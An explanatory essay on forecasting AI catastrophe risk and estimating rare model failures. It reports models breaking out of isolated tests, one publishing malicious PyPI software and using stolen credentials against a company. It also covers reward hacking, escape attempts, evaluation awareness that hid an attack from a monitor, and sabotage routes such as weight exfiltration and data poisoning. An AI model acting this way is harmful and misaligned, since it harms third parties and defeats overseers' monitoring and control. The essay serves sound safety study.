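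In June 2026 the panel revisited its forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The next round, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included separate questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people from any cause and one that AI causes directly. Repeating such questions can show whether new evidence is reducing disagreement among forecasters, which a single survey can't.

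### Bringing sceptics and worriers together

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. They chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group through a funder and a community that already took AI risk seriously, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure expert opinion in general.

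The participants read, argued online and met in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4.

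Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. These views can imply very different risks even with the same probabilities. If each of six steps has a 60% chance, the risk is about 5% when disaster requires all six and about 95% when safety does.

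Rosenberg and colleagues then asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a finding at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

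| | Sceptics' median risk by 2100 | Concerned group's median risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| If testers find these abilities by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| If they don't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. That figure is an average over two outcomes with very different effects. If testers did find such abilities, the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' would fall from about 250 to 25.

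The expected change is small partly for arithmetic reasons. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because the current estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, and a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how fast the world can change, and a few more years of data won't settle that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from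 an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far we should trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

### Combining 0.1% and 25%

A government that wants one number has to combine the forecasts. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%. Another common rule, the *geometric mean of odds*, multiplies the two odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 3) and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 55, or 1.8%.

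The choice of rule therefore changes the answer sevenfold. Extreme views also affect the two rules differently. If the sceptic had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.18%.

The arithmetic mean is right if you think one of the two forecasters has the correct view and have no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates of the same thing and their errors are about equally large when measured as ratios. The geometric mean also comes out the same whether the forecasters combine their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. For example, if both learn of a discovery that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, the geometric mean becomes 15% either way.

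With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the forecasts are updated before or after they are combined. Updating first gives 0.99% and 77%, which average 39%, while combining first gives 59%. The second figure is correct for someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right, because the discovery also makes it more likely that the concerned one is. Averaging the updated forecasts with equal weights ignores this change. No rule for combining forecasts can show which forecaster deserves more weight, but publishing both forecasts, or using Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, would at least let readers see the disagreement.

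### Multiplying steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the risk by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. The steps resemble one path through an event tree in nuclear engineering, except that every probability is a judgement.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, very capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
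| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

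Reviewers of Carlsmith's work gave their own probabilities for each of his steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the steps into an interactive model, reports that their median estimate of the overall risk was 9.15%. Based on a curve fitted to their answers, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept dividing the risk into steps.

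Each estimate is uncertain, so some analysts replace the single numbers with distributions. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did this for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when multiplying plausible estimates suggests there should be many. They showed that when the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, the average number of civilisations can be large even with a good chance that there are none.

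Others have tried to "dissolve" AI risk in the same way. One calculation used a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. Multiplying their typical answers for each step toward catastrophe gave a risk of 18.7%. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The calculation's best estimate was the geometric mean of odds across these results, 1.6%.

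A low probability at any step lowers the whole product, and high probabilities elsewhere can't make up for it because no step can exceed 100%. This doesn't mean the risk is low, because uncertainty about independent inputs changes the spread of the total but not its average. Suppose a path to catastrophe has two independent steps, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with equal probability. The possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the average is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance, so the probability of catastrophe is 25%.

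In the survey calculation, the arithmetic mean of the simulated results was 9.6%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The spread of results shows that finding out which kind of world we live in could be very valuable, but it doesn't justify replacing the mean with the headline figure.

Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. If an optimist gives each of six steps to catastrophe a 20% probability and a pessimist gives each 90%, their totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step lowers the average to 2.8%, because most mixtures include several of the optimist's low numbers. This mixing would be reasonable if their disagreements about the six steps were unrelated. But someone who thinks AI systems will be easy to align may also think they will be easy to stop, and a discovery that proved the optimist wrong about the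 first step should reduce confidence in the optimist's other answers.

In the survey, too, keeping each person's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. The same 42 people's answers can produce estimates from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on how an analyst combines them.

### Choosing a reference class

Many forecasters start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and then adjust. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects classes that might include the arrival of superhuman AI. The table gives the 50-year extinction risk that some of these classes suggest.

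| Reference class | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects, such as cars and medicines | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

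The highest arithmetic mean is about 1,200 times the lowest. Overall, Freitas-Groff finds priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Each class has some merit. Many arguments about AI takeover concern intelligence in general, so they should also apply to what humans did to mammoths. But AI systems, unlike humans in that case, are designed to be useful to the species they might threaten, and they might cause extinction in quite different ways. Asteroids and supernovae are well-studied threats to all of humanity, but they don't pursue goals or respond to defences.

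The figures for past inventions depend largely on how many inventions count as threatening. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a beta prior with both parameters at 0.5. A list of 81 threatening inventions would give a 0.61% chance that the next one causes extinction, the bottom of the range in the table. A list of seven would give 6.25%, close to the top. This is the zero-numerator problem again, but here someone must also decide which inventions were trials.

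Sceptics of the method call such arguments "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. This is a fair reason to use reference classes to examine a prior, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular prior, because the choice between mammoths and asteroids depends on how much AI systems will resemble rival agents, which the two sides already disagree about.

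### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable model, or a good record on comparable questions, and they argue that forecasts of AI extinction have none of these. They call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's hunch is not such a reason. They favor policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

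Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, but the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. They add that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. But that person should also bet as if the risk were 0.5%, so reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate.

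The strongest reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that. If the government states this assumption, critics can ask for its reasons. One reader of the essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI would increase it, and that a policy that works if the risk is negligible should also have to work if the risk is high.

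This reply doesn't give the forecasts any more authority. A government can calculate the 0.2% threshold from the costs and the rule's expected effect, without any forecasts. The experts' 3% is fifteen times that threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is less than twice it, which is a small margin when a different pooling rule can change an estimate sevenfold. The reasons behind the forecasts are more useful than the numbers. A minister can do little with the 3% alone except believe it or not, but if they know it depends mainly on whether people could stop a misbehaving system, they can ask for evidence about that.

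## Tests on AI systems and extrapolation to rare failures

Observing how an AI system behaves gives more direct evidence than a forecast, but a failure can be too rare to appear in testing and still happen regularly in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. The model would give about one harmful answer a day, but a developer who tested it on 10,000 queries before release would have a 99% chance of seeing none.

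Asking the same question many times reveals some of these failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Finding rarer failures this way requires too many answers to be practical. If a test finds no failures, researchers can't tell whether the probability of failure is 1 in 10 billion or billions of times smaller.

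### Making the failure more common

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare failure happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives the same answer once in ten tries, and draw 1,000 answers from the copy. About 100 are dangerous. Each was 10,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, so each counts as 1/10,000 of a dangerous answer. The total is 0.01 dangerous answers in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate.

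The copy has to fail in all the ways the original does. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of dangerous answer, nine times as often as the first, but the copy almost never does. The original's true rate of dangerous answers is then 1 in 10,000, but the estimate from the sample will probably still be 1 in 100,000, with no sign of the error.

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe copies by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance after another AI model reworded the request. A low estimate for one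 query is therefore weak evidence about the next. The method relies on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies, not on long tasks.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the copy's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the experiments that were easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, 95% of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Checking the method took so many samples that they could not use large models, so an estimate of one in a billion for a frontier model would be hard to confirm.

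### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling requires examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any examples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an extreme case where this is possible, in which a model uses a standard method called SHA-256 to turn its input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating all codes as equally likely gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256 for the chance that a random input would produce it.

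The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes something similar for AI models. Researchers would describe the activity in a network's first layer with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, then calculate the distribution this implies for each later layer in turn, up to the output. In the paper's example, an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 different ways at once. If each extreme has a 1% chance and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^40.

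If the 20 are not independent, the answer can be very wrong. For example, if the model detects an opportunity to cause harm in one input in a million, and this produces all 20 together, the probability of all 20 is at least one in a million. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty with backup systems that can fail from the same cause.

ARC particularly wants to detect a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would try to behave well in every test, but it would probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its probability of a catastrophic action might be tiny, but still much higher than that of a safe model, which could cause a complicated catastrophe only by accident. A good enough estimate of this probability could reveal the difference before anyone saw the model misbehave. This approach also requires a reliable way to recognise catastrophic actions, which ARC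 does not yet know how to build.

Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on three small language models. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular *token*, a word or part of a word. They used 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. One method based on internal activity split each recorded state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best.

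In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tends to overestimate them because the two parts of each state are not independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so four stages of 1% each give 1 in 100 million. It was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

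The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to simpler networks with random, untrained weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors below 30% in some cases when estimating probabilities 100 times lower than plain sampling could reach with similar computing effort. This is progress on the mathematics, but because the networks were untrained, the result doesn't show whether the method would work on a model that had learned to deceive.

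### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for a trend that continues from testing into use. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability is likely to rise as people send more queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to rise regularly, with its logarithm shrinking toward zero by about the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to the larger number of queries expected in use.

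For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be −2.67 for the worst of 10,000, which will produce the behaviour 0.2% of the time. The worst of 100,000 will produce it 1.7% of the time.

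The researchers tested the method on generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

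The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000 to produce that average.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in testing, and that they won't adapt their requests to the model's answers. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the pattern to hold for billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive.

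Extrapolating from a trend in ordinary failures can also miss a failure with a different cause. The ten worst results from 1,000 tasks would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when it finds a password that would give it control of a data centre.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

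This is much better than most forecasts of rare events, but the misbehaviour was not extremely rare. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although they beat this assumption for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

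They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. A behaviour just below that threshold could produce almost 30,000 bad replies a day in a service that gives a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often rarer behaviours occur without access to a model's weights, and tests it on replies that use excessive computing resources.

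### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar cases and found three. The models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

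In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering records for the testing organisation METR. They found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to the company's September assessment, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

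The rate of harmful behaviour depends on what counts as a trial.

| Trials | Harmful cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 incidents in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Test runs in the first search | 3 incidents in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the exercise | 82% of 150 runs | about 4 in 5 |

The first rate is very low partly because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack a real company. The last rate is probably too high for ordinary hacking exercises, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. It is still more relevant than the first rate to a company deciding whether to give a model internet access and a hacking task.

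The search may also have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same reasoning accompanied the attack and hid it from the monitor, so the model's failure and the monitor's failure were not independent.

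No failures graver than these four have been found. If a search of 481 million transcripts missed none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their rate at about 1 in 160 million. At that rate, we would still expect about three such failures in the next 481 million transcripts, which would be far too many if one could be irreversible. The models in the known incidents did not try to hide what they had done. In a graver failure a model might, and searching more transcripts with the same method would not help if the method could not recognise a concealed failure.

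### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a passed test when a dangerous model behaves well because it recognises the test. Suppose a test never fails a safe model, and catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it but none of those that do. In the table below, the second column gives the likelihood ratio for a pass, and the last two columns assume a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous.

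| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Posterior after one pass | Posterior after ten independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.2% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 50% | 60% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 92% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is optimistic, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones.

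The first column is for how often a dangerous model would notice that a scenario looks artificial and change its behaviour. Developers can't use their measured rate of evaluation awareness directly, because a safe model may notice this and behave as it would anyway. A dangerous model might also have more reason to look for clues. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

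Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Replaying conversations therefore removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. But it can only reproduce situations that users have already created, and these may not include a chance for the model to seize real power.

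Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic's newest models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was fake. These failures are therefore weaker evidence of danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had also said its environment was fake when it was on the real internet, so developers can't safely ignore such failures.

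### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers deliberately train dangerous models to measure what share of them a test catches. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran it on eight of its production models. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that the attack was possible in the simulation and that the test can detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

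The result is much less informative about models that are dangerous in other ways. If a dangerous model would attack in 38% of runs, ten independent runs without an attack lower a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.09%. If it would attack in only 1% of runs, the same ten runs lower that probability only to 9.1%. Mythos 5 never attacked in this simulation, although it had carried out the most serious of the real attacks, so this test alone would not have revealed the problem.

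Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave may be easier to catch, because the researchers choose the bad behaviour and train the model to show it often. A flaw that arises by accident may appear only in unusual conditions that nobody thought to test. For example, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

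Developers also fix the problems that their tests reveal, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones the tests miss. Suppose ordinary training produces 100 flaws and a test catches 90. After developers fix those, the test catches none of the remaining ten, even though it would still catch 90% of a new set of planted flaws similar to the original 100. Planted flaws can show that a test is bad, but a test that catches them may still miss flaws that arise in ordinary training.

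The trained version of Opus 4.8 is still more realistic than a model with an arbitrary planted flaw, because ordinary training can also reward cheating by accident. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models in tests of whether they try to escape restrictions.

### Will the evidence carry over?

Researchers ran all these tests on systems that people could still stop and correct. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that evidence from systems too weak to do lasting harm will not carry over to the first system capable of it. If so, experience with earlier models can't prepare developers for the "first critical try".

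One reason to believe this is that gaining power could change how a system behaves. A system with goals its developers didn't intend has little reason to rebel while it would lose, but once it could win, rebellion might serve those same goals. Anthropic's risk report lists a milder version of this concern, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Others think that AI abilities and failures grow gradually enough for developers to learn from them. They expect that before any system could take over the world, weaker systems could escape for a day or damage one company, and that their attempts would serve as warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found something like this intermediate stage. It concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge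 or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, which would leave little time to learn from the warnings.

The 2026 incidents support the gradual view in one respect, because the worst of them were extreme examples of a familiar problem. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same faults in earlier models, which were reckless and tended to explain away inconvenient evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described several less serious cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

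But recognising the pattern afterwards is much easier than predicting how bad the next case will be. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 had such severe problems. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises that rewarded accepting limits. Tests at the time showed only a small difference between them, within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released the version users were likely to prefer, the one without the exercises. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

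Later tests also show that a trend can poorly predict the next model's failure rate, even when the same kind of failure recurs. In simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its restrictions, Opus 4.7 tried to escape in 48% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 35%. Another proportional fall of that size would have put Mythos 5 at about 26%, but its rate was 59%. The rate for the next model, Mythos 5.1, was 0%.

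If failures grow gradually, researchers should find milder versions of the next serious failure in earlier models, and forecasts based on those models should be roughly right about how often it occurs. A serious failure with no milder version before it would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view, especially if it appeared just as models became able to get away with it.

A sudden failure would be stronger evidence than another gradual one. Suppose that under the gradual view, there is a 90% chance that every serious failure in the next few models will have a milder predecessor. Under the opposing view, the chance might be 70%, because those models may be too weak to gain anything from a surprise. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would raise the probability of the gradual view only to 56% if every failure had a predecessor, but would lower it to 25% if at least one did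 not.

Researchers could look for a sudden change by offering models increasingly valuable opportunities to take control of a computer system that is secretly contained. A steady rise in misbehaviour would support the gradual view, while good behaviour followed by an abrupt change would support the sudden one. But a model that recognised the experiment could behave well throughout, and even if a model was fooled, the results would only show how it responds to opportunities that researchers know how to fake.

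## Safety arguments that rest on a prior

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to use has to consider how earlier models behaved, how the training worked and what the company's safeguards would catch, because no test result settles the question by itself. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument so that other people can check each step.

### How a safety case is built

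The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The writer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about hacking. The main claim is that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, reasons a step might fail.

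This is an *inability argument*, meaning an argument that the model can't cause the harm. A *control argument* is that the model could cause harm, but safeguards would prevent it. A *trustworthiness argument* is that the model could cause harm even with the safeguards in place, but won't.

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases defend only the release of a finished model, and rely mainly on tests having found nothing wrong with it. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only one check on those decisions. A good design record matters for the prior because it gives an assessor reasons for confidence that don't depend on the final tests. But AI developers have less of this evidence than aircraft makers, since they can rarely trace a model's tendencies to particular design decisions.

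### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment covers two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one called Model 2, and considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could help future misaligned models by planting flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It could escape with its own weights, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

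For these eight routes, the report divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment Anthropic already knows about from its models' behaviour, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations (context-dependent). The risk from each kind is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that safeguards fail.

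| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm if nothing stopped it | Would safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover the danger well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately building in misalignment is low. Claim 7 is supported essentially by Anthropic having thought hard about other routes and found none that mattered. The list of routes may therefore be incomplete, a doubt the reviewers of WASH-1400 also had about its list of reactor accidents.

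The case for Claim 5 is that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try many times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and staff would notice at least one and fix the problem. If monitors catch 30% of attempts, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. That is reassuring when the harm builds up slowly. But monitors have to catch an irreversible act, such as a model escaping with its weights, before it succeeds, and the first attempt has a 70% chance of getting past them. Anthropic therefore argues separately that its safeguards would probably stop irreversible acts.

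### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check and restrain them. A model with such capabilities could plan or carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that monitors would notice. The claim doesn't appear in the table, but most of the table depends on it. If a misaligned model would show detectable signs, finding none is good evidence that the model isn't misaligned.

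Suppose an assessor's prior for severe, pervasive misalignment is 5%. Monitoring and tests would expose a misaligned model 95% of the time if it couldn't hide its misalignment, but only 5% of the time if it could. If the assessor thinks a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to hide, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 0.3%. If that chance is 50%, a clean record lowers it only to 2.6%.

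A failure of Claim 1 would also weaken several other claims. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the model has a 0.5% chance of being severely misaligned, and safeguards have a 20% chance of failing. If it is false, those chances are 5% and 90%. The overall risk is then 0.54%, and five-sixths of it comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. An assessor who multiplied the average chance of misalignment by the average chance that safeguards fail would get only 0.26%, because that calculation treats the two as independent.

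### Where earlier models supply the prior

The first claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report was titled "Prior expectations" and began with experience of earlier models. In August the same material became Claim 3.1, which is that this experience makes unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new models. The reasoning is that Anthropic trained the earlier models in similar ways, would have noticed such misalignment in them, and didn't find any.

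Anthropic can be fairly sure that a weak model wasn't hiding anything, but it is a poor guide to a much stronger model. A recent model is a better guide, but it is also more likely to have been able to hide something. Even if the safety record of every earlier model is right, a short run of safe models better supports calling an unsafe next model "unlikely" than "very unlikely", as in the earlier Laplace calculation for development methods.

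Anthropic uses three more arguments to move from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". Claim 3.2 is that such misalignment would probably be easy to see, because when Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Claim 3.3 is that the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment without any sign appearing during training. Claim 3.4 relies on the alignment tests, and is the only one of the four arguments that is mainly about how the new models behaved in tests. The first three supply the prior.

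### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating stayed at "very low" in February and April 2026, although in April Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it changed the rating to "low".

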